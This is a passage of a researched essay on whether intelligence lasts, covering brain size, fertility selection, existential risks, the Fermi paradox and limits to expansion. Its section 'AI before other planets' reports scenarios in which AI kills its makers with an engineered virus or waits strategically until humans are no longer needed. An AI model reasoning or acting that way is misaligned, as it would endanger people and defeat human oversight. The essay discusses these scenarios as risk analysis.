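The loss can also be reversible. Animals that escape from farms usually keep their smaller brains, but in 2023 Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues found that American mink in Poland were an exception. Farmed mink there have smaller braincases than their wild ancestors, but populations descended from escaped mink have regained much of the lost size. If people lost intelligence after coming to depend on machines, and the machines then failed, selection might restore some of it, provided people survived long enough.

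### Have human brains shrunk?

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected the brain volumes of 985 humans, apes and extinct relatives from the past 10 million years. They used change-point analysis, fitting a series of straight lines to the data to estimate when the trend changed. Brain size began increasing faster about 2.1 million years ago, and the increase slowed somewhat about 1.5 million years ago. Brain size then began to decline sharply about 3,000 years ago, with a plausible range of 1,000 to 5,000 years.

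They suggest that people needed less brain once they could store knowledge in writing and rely on specialists. They compare this to ant colonies, which make good decisions although each ant has a tiny brain. If they are right, a mild version of what Schroeder's second argument describes has already happened to us, except that shared knowledge rather than instinct replaced individual thought.

In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) found no such decline in the same data. More than half of the skulls came from the most recent 100 years, and only 23 were between 1,000 and 5,000 years old. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, although complex societies arose at different times in different regions. Villmoare and Grabowski restricted the data to our own species and averaged them by century so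 that the many recent skulls wouldn't dominate. They found no significant change point in either the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000.

In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva's team objects that averaging by century gives a single odd skull as much weight as hundreds of skulls from another century. They added skulls from the critical period to the data and removed a disputed collection. Members of our species who lived before the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, had an average brain volume of 1,458 cc. The team estimates that people today average about 1,330 cc, 9% less. They also cite nearly 90 years of earlier work that found a decline.

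Two groups of skulls can differ in average brain size because of how the skulls were chosen, even if brains haven't evolved. Men's brains are larger than women's on average, mostly because men are larger. If the gap is 140 cc, a sample that is 80% male will average 42 cc more than one with equal numbers of each sex. De Caro (2024), in a commentary on the reply, found signs that a group of 25 skulls from about 11,500 years ago contained too many men.

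This probably isn't the whole explanation. The anthropologist Maciej Henneberg kept the sexes separate in a study of nearly 13,000 skulls, mostly from Europe, and found declines of 10% to 17% since the Middle Stone Age. Shrinking bodies don't explain it either, because DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that losing about 5 kilograms of body weight would reduce the brain by only 22 cc. So a decline at some point since the ice age seems likely, but the date of 3,000 years ago and the explanation based on shared knowledge are much less certain.

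Even a real decline in brain size might have had little effect on intelligence. Among people alive today, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores is only about 0.2. If the same weak relationship held over time, the shrinkage of roughly one standard deviation would predict a drop of about 3 IQ points. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* notes that the decline coincided with rapid cultural and technological progress. That doesn't prove that individuals stayed as clever, since a society can accumulate inventions while its members become slightly worse at inventing.

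### Who has more children today

Genetic data can show whether selection is now acting on traits related to intelligence. Researchers use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. The best-known score predicts how long people stay in education.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated this score for 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children, mainly because they started later, and the effect was stronger in women. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how much education people had received, so time spent in education is not the only reason for it. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education,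 so according to Kong and colleagues the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

The economist David Hugh-Jones and Tobias Edwards later studied three generations of Americans and estimated a decline equivalent to 0.6 IQ points per generation. They put the Icelandic estimate at 0.9 points every 30 years in a passage quoted in *Natural Selection in Modern Humans*. They also found stronger selection against variants linked to good self-rated health than against those linked to cognitive performance, so the pattern isn't specific to intelligence.

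Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, looked for the reason in data from about 410,000 British people. Of the 33 scores they tested, those that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. They argue that a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also means a parent who stays at home gives up more income, and that for many people the second effect is stronger. The pattern was concentrated among poorer people, younger parents and people without a live-in partner, and it reversed among those who became parents later.

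Because the cause is economic, the pattern could change within a generation or two, for example if childcare became cheap. It isn't universal even now. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay found in 2019 that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who scored higher on the army's intelligence test had more children.

At 0.9 points every 30 years, the average would fall by 30 points in 1,000 years. But there is little reason to expect the trend to last that long, since it depends on modern contraception, schools and careers. It is also small compared with the effects of environment. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, ten times as fast as the estimated genetic decline. Better schooling and nutrition can't keep raising scores forever, though, so a slow genetic decline could eventually matter.

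Polygenic scores are a poor measure of intelligence. In the American sample in *The relationship between cognitive decline and a genetic predictor of educational attainment*, a polygenic score for educational attainment explained about 10% of the differences in years of schooling. Schooling itself depends on health, personality and money as well as intelligence.

Some of the score's predictive power comes from families rather than from a child's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to education often have more books and higher incomes, so their children get both the variants and the advantages. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* tested this in 1,095 families. The link between a child's score and achievement at age 16 was 34% weaker after controlling for the parents' scores.

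The meaning of the score also changes with society. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compared British people born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The score predicted education better in the later groups, while the share with university degrees rose from 9% to 31%.

Ancient DNA suggests the opposite trend over longer periods. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed the genomes of 8,433 people who had lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years and 6,510 people living today. Genetic variants that are now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher income had become more common over that time, and the change was too consistent to be due to chance. The researchers warn that these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, so nobody knows how the variants affected early farmers.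 The variants might have spread because they improved health or some other trait.

Brain size and these variants appear to have moved in opposite directions over roughly the same period, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what happened to intelligence, and both may be. The genetic studies do show that selection on such traits can change direction within a few thousand years, so a trend measured over one century is weak evidence about the next million years.

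### Will the desire for children spread?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gives a more general reason why present trends may not last. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he observes that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, not a desire to reproduce as such. These feelings were enough in our ancestors' world, but with contraception they no longer are. Bostrom calls the result an evolutionary disequilibrium.

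If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects selection to close the gap. People might evolve a direct wish for many children or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultures that encourage large families could spread even faster than such genes. Either change would affect intelligence only indirectly. Clever people now have fewer children partly because they have other things to do, a difference that could disappear if everyone badly wanted a large family.

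Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this idea into population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). Children from large families tend to have more children themselves, and they make up a larger share of the next generation. In their model, fertility therefore rises again instead of settling at a low level, and the world's population grows larger than the United Nations projected.

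Samuel Arenberg, Kevin Kuruc and colleagues disputed this in 2022, in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Their main point is that many children from large families don't go on to have large families. If women in a high-fertility group have *f* children on average, and a share *r* of those children stay in the group's way of life, the group multiplies each generation by about

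*r* × *f*/2

It grows only if this is more than 1. With four children per woman, more than half of them have to stay.

The table shows an invented population of 100, with 90 people in a group averaging 1.5 children per woman and 10 in a group averaging 4. It leaves out early deaths and anyone joining the high-fertility group from outside.

| Generation | Total if all children stay | Total if 40% of high-fertility children stay |
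|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 91 | 76 |
| 3 | 118 | 65 |

Some real groups are well above the threshold. The Amish in North America have had about six children per woman, and roughly 85% of them stay, so the group more than doubles each generation. But Arenberg and colleagues note that fertility is falling even in groups where it has been high. If it falls below two in every group, even perfect transmission from parents to children cannot prevent decline.

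Collins and Page have the stronger argument over very long periods, because a single group that kept its birth rate high and retained its members would eventually outnumber everyone else. It is unclear whether any group can do both for centuries while living beside a society that could attract its children away. The Amish usually end formal schooling at about 14, so if such groups became the majority, the world might produce much less research. That would be a cultural change, and their children would still inherit the ability to learn science.

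### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The population could become very small before fertility recovers. If each generation were 25% smaller than the last, 8 billion people would become about 1 billion after seven generations and fewer than a million after 32.

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones models how a shrinking population would affect innovation. In his model, people produce new ideas and an idea can benefit everyone at once, so a growing population keeps producing more ideas and higher living standards. If the population shrinks steadily, new ideas dwindle to nothing, and living standards level off while the number of people falls towards zero.

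If each generation is 75% as large as the one before, all future generations together will contain only three times as many people as the present one (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3). If each person contributed as many ideas as people do today, they would discover only three times as much as the present generation. They would probably discover less, because easy ideas tend to come first.

This danger differs from Schroeder's because nobody in Jones's model becomes less intelligent. The last thousand people could be as clever as any who ever lived, but they would be too few to keep much of their technology working, and one bad epidemic could kill them all. The model's result also depends on ideas coming from human researchers. Machines that could do research would keep producing new ideas as the population fell, though they wouldn't by themselves stop the decline.

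## Does intelligence tend to destroy those who have it?

A species would have many generations to notice that it was slowly losing its intelligence, but it might have no time to notice the danger if it invented something that killed everyone.

The argument that intelligence leads to self-destruction rests on three claims. Knowledge accumulates, so the worst thing people can do keeps getting worse. Techniques become cheaper and easier, so more people can use them. Evolved motives such as revenge and the desire for status hardly change in a thousand years, and institutions often change more slowly than technology. If this continues, someone able to destroy civilisation will eventually do so, on purpose or by accident.

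The trend in institutions is the least certain. Nuclear weapons are more than 80 years old, but only nine states have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball because it has been lucky rather than careful.

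Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it takes only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The first physicist to realise this could not keep it secret for long, because persuading colleagues to stop publishing would mean telling them why. If even a few hundred people then wanted to destroy a city, hundreds of cities would be lost.

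Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom describes four ways such a world could be vulnerable.

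| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Missile submarines that an enemy can easily track |
| Many small harms add up | A climate several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

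Only the first requires anyone to want destruction, so catching would-be mass murderers would not be enough.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question. He sets a low threshold for devastation: the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Nearly seven billion people could survive such an event, so the hypothesis could be true even if intelligence itself faced little threat.

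### Engineered diseases

*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every species that reaches space will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

If *E* people could each release such a pathogen, and each has a small chance *P* of doing so in a given year, their civilisation lasts about 1/(*EP*) years on average. With 100,000 capable people and a chance of one in ten million each, that is 100 years. With a million people, it falls to 10 years. If we estimate *E* from the number of people who publish biotechnology research, even optimistic guesses about *P* give a median survival time of decades to centuries.

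A constant risk of self-destruction may not overcome the universality objection, that an explanation of cosmic silence fails if even one civilisation escapes and spreads. At a constant risk, half of the remaining civilisations die in each median lifetime, so only about one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 median lifetimes. If the median is 100 years, that takes 8,000 years. But a civilisation that could settle other worlds within 500 years would have to survive only five median lifetimes, and one in 32 would do so. In 1978, Carl Sagan considered self-destruction as an explanation of the silence and called such despair "quite premature" (quoted in Nielsen 2023).

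The formula also assumes that every release kills everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) points out that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly all humans and kill almost everyone it infected, or make them infertile. The epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but millions survived. Experts disagree widely about the chance that an engineered disease causes extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call it "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the next century.

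Mirror bacteria might be worse than any virus. They would be artificial cells built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on them because the bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. People who escaped infection might have little to eat, because crops and livestock could die too.

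### Too much heat

A civilisation could also ruin its planet without releasing a weapon. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner projected the growth of population and energy use, and predicted that humanity would run out of food or room, or overheat the planet, between about 2020 and 2050. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeated his calculations with newer data. Most of the predicted food and population crises disappeared because population growth had slowed.

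Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Human energy use is now roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If it kept growing by 2% to 2.6% a year, it would reach 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts between 2290 and 2370. Even without greenhouse gases, that would warm the planet by about 12°C, roughly the most people could endure. Switching to solar power would delay this by only 40 to 60 years, since dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

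Such dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Von Hoerner assumed that energy use grows 7% a year, and lowering that to 2.6% moves the 12°C limit from 2090 to 2290. Mullan and Haqq-Misra put "doomsday" in quotation marks because they mean a date by which something has to change. Their model shows that growth on Earth must end, but a civilisation could slow its growth or move its industry into space.

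### AI before other planets

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys nearly all civilisations before they can live on more than one planet. He argues that improving AI depends mostly on computing, whereas settling another planet requires overcoming limits of energy, materials and biology. A civilisation therefore builds machines more intelligent than itself while everyone still lives on one planet. States might put AI in charge of weapons, and a conflict could escalate into nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Or the machines might decide that their makers use too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

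Garrett concludes that civilisations send out detectable signals for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by how long they stay detectable. He assumes that about 0.1 stars with suitable planets form each year, and that one such planet in ten produces a technical civilisation. That gives about 0.01 new civilisations a year, so one or two would be detectable at any time.

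The silence fits this estimate but doesn't support it, because the sky would look just as empty if civilisations were much rarer and lasted much longer. Garrett acknowledges that biologists often suggest far fewer than one suitable planet in ten produces a civilisation.

A bigger problem is that an AI that kills its makers still exists afterwards. Garrett himself says machine civilisations would be especially well suited to exploring space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once a civilisation has advanced AI and self-running industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least a few quiet probes.

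So of Garrett's two routes, only a war that destroys the machines too would end intelligence. An AI might also die out if it killed its makers while it still needed them to run power stations and chip factories, but an AI clever enough to defeat them would have good reason to wait. Being replaced by AI would still be a catastrophe for humans. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Whether the successors would care about anything worthwhile is a separate question.

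### The natural extinction rate

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated an upper limit on the yearly risk that natural causes would wipe out a species like ours. If that risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). They used a conservative age of 200,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the risk is probably below that too. Using the age of the genus *Homo*, two million years, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000, but this figure is less convincing as a guide to one species because every other species in the genus died out.

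Our long record might reflect luck rather than safety because of the observation selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that a species needs some further step, such as language or writing, before it can study its own past. If that step happens by chance, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is, because where extinction comes quickly, the few species that take the step in time must take it early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, the lucky ones would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

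The exception is a step that always takes the same long time. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, all scientists would find at least that much history behind them and could infer nothing about the risk from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe, so at least part of the timing varied a lot. The limits are also consistent with evidence less affected by this bias, such as how long other mammal species last and the roughly six million years between impacts by asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide.

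Human-made dangers are too new to have a similar record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would put the risk of extinction that year at 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural limit. The one in a thousand is a guess, though, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They also cite a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the natural limits may be too low for today's world, because modern societies depend on fragile systems our ancestors didn't have. A volcanic winter that hunter-gatherers survived might lead nuclear-armed countries to fight over food.

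### Lasting a million years

Even a small risk becomes enormous if it never falls. The table gives the odds of survival at various constant risks.

| Risk per century | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99% | 0.005% |

A risk of 0.1% a century, close to the natural limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, leaves almost no chance of lasting a million years. Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent ruin) in the next century at one in six. If that risk stayed the same, the chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years would be about 1 in 80 million. His figure is a judgement, but no civilisation could avoid catastrophe for long at anything like that level of risk.

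The odds of survival are much better if the risk falls over time. Suppose it starts at 1% a century and halves every thousand years. The first thousand years contribute a risk of about 10%, the next thousand 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. These add up to only 20%, and the chance of lasting forever is about 82%. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that a risk that falls quickly enough leaves some chance of surviving forever. If the risk falls more slowly in the long run, from 1% in the first century to 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third, 0.25% in the fourth and so on, the total grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. But the total grows so slowly that the chance of lasting a billion years is still about 85%.

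The risk might fall if the urn eventually ran out. With a 1% chance of drawing a fatal ball each century and 100 centuries of invention left, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of emptying the urn safely. It would still need to guard against the dangerous things it had already invented. Its intelligence might also decline once discovery ended, because selection seems to favour intelligence only while new problems keep appearing, and discovery is one source of them.

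### Settlements that fail together

The other way to survive is to live in many places. *Survival Strategies* (2008) contrasts two approaches to lasting forever, "being many or being smart". Natural selection relies on numbers, while a single civilisation has to rely on intelligence. A civilisation with many settlements could use both.

Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance of dying in any century, and the survivors quickly replace any losses. If the settlements fail independently, the chance of two both dying in the same century is 1 in 10,000, and each extra settlement adds protection in the same way as Ćirković's rings of safety mechanisms. Any fixed number would still fail eventually, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time. For example, a civilisation could start with two settlements and add a third after 1,000 years, a fourth after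 10,000, a fifth after 100,000, and so on. It would have about a 99.9% chance of lasting forever, and it would need only eight settlements in its first billion years.

This depends almost entirely on whether the risks to each settlement are independent. If some danger has a 0.01% chance per century of killing every settlement at once, the chance of lasting a million years is at most 37%, however many settlements there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to be the main risk in practice.

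Distance protects settlements from some dangers much better than from others. An asteroid or a supervolcano affects one planet. A disease would have to survive a long journey and get past quarantine. A nearby exploding star could damage every planet in a solar system, so to protect against that, a civilization must settle other solar systems. Garrett thinks that if AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster. But an AI can travel wherever a radio signal can, and settlements that run the same software might all fail in the same way. Settlements could also attack one another, and a large collection of them might become a tempting target.

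### After a collapse

Most catastrophes would leave survivors. Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, and thinks this seems unlikely (80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. If the survivors could feed themselves and their numbers grew by 0.1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 9,200 years.

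Rebuilding technology might take a similar amount of time. Past societies took about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 more to develop complex states and perhaps 500 to industrialise, which suggests around 5,000 years from hunting and gathering to a modern economy. This estimate is optimistic because it counts only places where each step succeeded. Humans existed for nearly 300,000 years before they farmed, and industrialisation may have started independently only once. Survivors would have books and ruins to learn from, but earlier people would already have used much of the most accessible coal and metal.

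The risk of extinction from repeated collapses would add up. If one happened every 10,000 years and 1% of them ended in extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb could cause this kind of cycle, since each new civilisation would remember or rediscover how to build it once it could make glass and electricity again. People might then remain as intelligent as they are now for hundreds of thousands of years without keeping an advanced civilisation for long.

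## Why might an intelligent civilisation stop expanding?

A civilisation could keep its intelligence, avoid destroying itself and still never settle another star. It would be hard to see from Earth, and more vulnerable than one with many settlements, because a single disaster could reach everybody. Several writers think most civilisations end up this way, but disagree about why. Growth might hit a limit, or a civilisation might choose to stop because it fears a crisis, prefers to wait, loses interest in the outside world or distrusts its own settlers.

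### The light cage

In 2002 the space engineer Colin McInnes asked whether settling space could keep up with a growing population. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, explains his argument. Suppose a civilisation fills a sphere of radius *r*, and its population grows by a fraction *g* each year. To avoid crowding, the volume of the sphere has to grow by the same fraction. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the radius has to grow by *g*/3 a year, and the frontier has to move outwards at a speed of

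*gr*/3

As a sphere gets larger, its edge has to move faster to keep the volume growing at a constant rate, *g*. The edge can't move faster than the speed of light, *c*, so the sphere can't sustain that rate once its radius, *r*, exceeds 3*c*/*g*. At 1% growth a year, this limit is 300 light-years. A civilisation that started with a sphere the size of Earth would reach it in about 8,000 years.

McInnes called this limit the light cage. Beyond it, the settled volume can grow no faster than the cube of time, while the population still grows exponentially. The table shows what follows if the frontier moves at the speed of light, with each quantity starting at 1.

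| Years after reaching the limit | Settled volume | Population | People per unit of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 27 | 403 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 22,000 | 270 |
| 2,000 | 451 | 485 million | 1.1 million |

McInnes expected this to end in a collapse that might leave too few resources for a second attempt. Wiley points out that a realistic cage would be far smaller. If ships are slow and settlers need decades to build new ones, the frontier might advance at 5% of the speed of light, which would give the cage a radius of 15 light-years. Only 52 stars lie within that distance. If each could support as many people as Earth, they would all be full about 400 years after Earth was.

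McInnes's cage argument is a good argument against using space settlement to relieve crowding, but a weak reason to think settlement would stop. The model treats empty space as if people could live in it, so real limits come much sooner. At 1% growth a year, humanity would outweigh the Earth in about 3,000 years. Any civilisation that lasts long enough to reach the cage must therefore have already stopped growing exponentially. Human population growth is already slowing, before anyone has left the solar system. McInnes conceded that a civilisation could hold its population steady in settled regions and let it grow only at the frontier. It would then fill the galaxy in a few million years.

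### Slow growth or collapse

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that exponential growth uses up resources, so a civilisation that grows this way eventually slows down or collapses. This argument is broader than those that depend on the speed of light. It challenges the usual assumption of people who expect aliens to fill the galaxy, which is that they would spread exponentially, as humans spread across Earth. Some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, never grew like this, though they are as intelligent as anyone else.

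Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilisations rules out only those that keep growing exponentially. Slower-growing ones might exist but not have reached us yet. A "graveyard civilisation" might also have filled the galaxy and then collapsed, leaving remains that nobody has found.

Wiley draws the opposite conclusion from the example of the !Kung. The societies that spread over most of the planet were the ones that expanded quickly, before they burned out.

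In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) identify a bigger problem: how fast each society grows is separate from how fast settlement spreads. A world with a steady population of 10 billion could send out 200 settlers every 10,000 years with little effect on its population. It might do so out of curiosity or because of a religious quarrel, even if it had enough land and food.

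Wright and colleagues calculated how long it would take to fill the galaxy at roughly this pace. They assumed that every settled system launches one ship every 10,000 years, that ships travel at 30 kilometres per second and no farther than 33 light-years, and that technology never improves. A voyage to a nearby star takes about 100,000 years, but stars drift past one another at similar speeds, which brings new ones within range and scatters the settled ones around the galaxy. They found that settlement would reach the whole galaxy in at most 100 million to a billion years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years.

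*The Grass of the Universe* (Likavčan, 2025) defends and extends the Sustainability Solution. On this account, a civilisation that lasts must keep its economy steady or let it shrink, and its technology eventually becomes part of the planet's living systems again. It may be too busy looking after its planet to do anything we could see from Earth. This plausibly describes a typical long-lived civilisation, but sending one ship every 10,000 years would take up very little of its time.

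### Burnout or a steady state

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) offer a more specific reason for growth to end, which they borrow from research on cities by physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues. Bettencourt's group found that many features of a city grow faster than its population *N*. Wages, patents and crime are roughly proportional to *N*^*β*, with *β* about 1.2. A city twice as large therefore has about 2.3 times as much of each, or 15% more per person, probably because people in larger cities meet more often.

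Bettencourt's team turned this into an equation for population growth:

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^*β* − (*R*/*E*)*N*

Here *Y*₀*N*^*β* is the resources the city has, *R* is what it takes to maintain one person, and *E* is what it takes to add one. If *β* were exactly 1, growth would be exponential. When *β* is above 1, the growth rate itself rises as the city grows, and the equation gives an infinite population after a finite time. Leaving out maintenance, a population now growing by a fraction *g* a year gets there in

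1/((*β* − 1)*g*) years

With *β* at 1.2 and growth at 1%, that is 500 years. Exponential growth would multiply the population by only about 150 in the same time.

No real population becomes infinite, so the city must either collapse or find an innovation that restarts the equation with new values. But each restart begins with a larger population, and the time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/*N*^(*β* − 1). If *β* is 1.2, a population 32 times as large has half as long to find the next innovation.

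Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the planet into one city. Crises would then become more frequent until one arrived before the civilisation could deal with it, an outcome they call burnout. A civilisation that understood the danger in time could choose stability over growth, which they call a homeostatic awakening. Their small-scale examples of such a choice are the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the cut in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. In both cases the civilisation stops expanding into space, because it either can't continue or no longer wants to.

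In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) doubt that a pattern in cities applies to a civilisation. The pattern varies even among cities, with *β* at about 0.87 for crime in India. Wong and Bartlett mention abandoned cities such as Babylon and Angkor, but Jackson and Criado-Perez reply that these were local collapses and that neighbouring societies took over much of what remained. They also think governments can learn from places that have already been through a crisis. Even a few civilisations that kept growing would undermine the theory as an explanation of the silence.

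World population is a more direct test, and it goes against the theory. It grew by more than 2% a year in the 1960s and now grows by less than 1%, although people have become far more connected. Under the equation, growth should have sped up. Crises would also become more frequent only slowly, because with *β* at 1.2 the population has to grow 100,000-fold before the time between them falls to a tenth. Wong and Bartlett suggest that *β* might rise once machines mostly exchange information with one another, but acknowledge that there is no evidence for their hypothesis yet.

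### Waiting for a colder universe

Perhaps old civilisations have finished expanding and gone to sleep. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's summer sleep. The argument applies to a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible, perhaps because its members live as software.

A computer that erases one bit of information must release heat of at least

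*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Computers can avoid most erasing, in principle, by running every step so that it can be reversed. They still have to erase bits to correct errors. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits that a joule can erase, and the universe cools as it expands, until it reaches a minimum temperature.

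| Time from now | Background temperature | Least energy to erase a bit | Bits per joule compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | about 3 K | 3 × 10⁻²³ J | 1 |
| 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁻³¹ J | 300 million |
| 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 10³⁰ |

At the lowest temperature, the mass of the Earth could power more computing than the observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer running at 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, but even then, waiting would greatly increase the amount of computing a civilisation could do. A dormant civilisation could also leave the stars shining, since an average star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime.

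Aestivation gives a civilisation a reason to delay using resources, but not a reason to stop expanding. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation takes over a large region before it sleeps, then leaves machines to guard it. They accept that civilisations sleeping without expanding would not explain why we see no signs of alien life, because less patient civilisations could still spread.

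Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait either. The calculation assumes that a computer must release its heat into the background radiation of space. It could instead use anything that has not yet reached equilibrium, such as a hot block of material beside a cold one. Heat flowing between the blocks can drive an engine that clears the computer's memory and moves the disorder into the cold block, until both blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it erases depends on how far the blocks were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky.

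As long as the civilisation keeps the heat inside the blocks, it can still benefit from a colder sky later. It has a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to equilibrium, which is very far off because the present universe is full of hot stars in cold space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to expand, since even inert matter could be made into containers that trap background radiation for use as a cold reservoir.

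This seems to defeat the original argument, at least for a civilisation whose machines come close to the limits of physics. A civilisation with less efficient machines would release some heat into space whenever it computed, so it would still gain something by waiting.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilisations shrink. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) describes his idea, first presented at a Royal Society conference in 2010, that intelligence everywhere moves into smaller and denser spaces, where it can simulate more and more. Computers have already developed this way, from machines that filled a room to chips the size of a fingernail. According to *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the process ends in something like a black hole, where computing would be as dense and efficient as possible.

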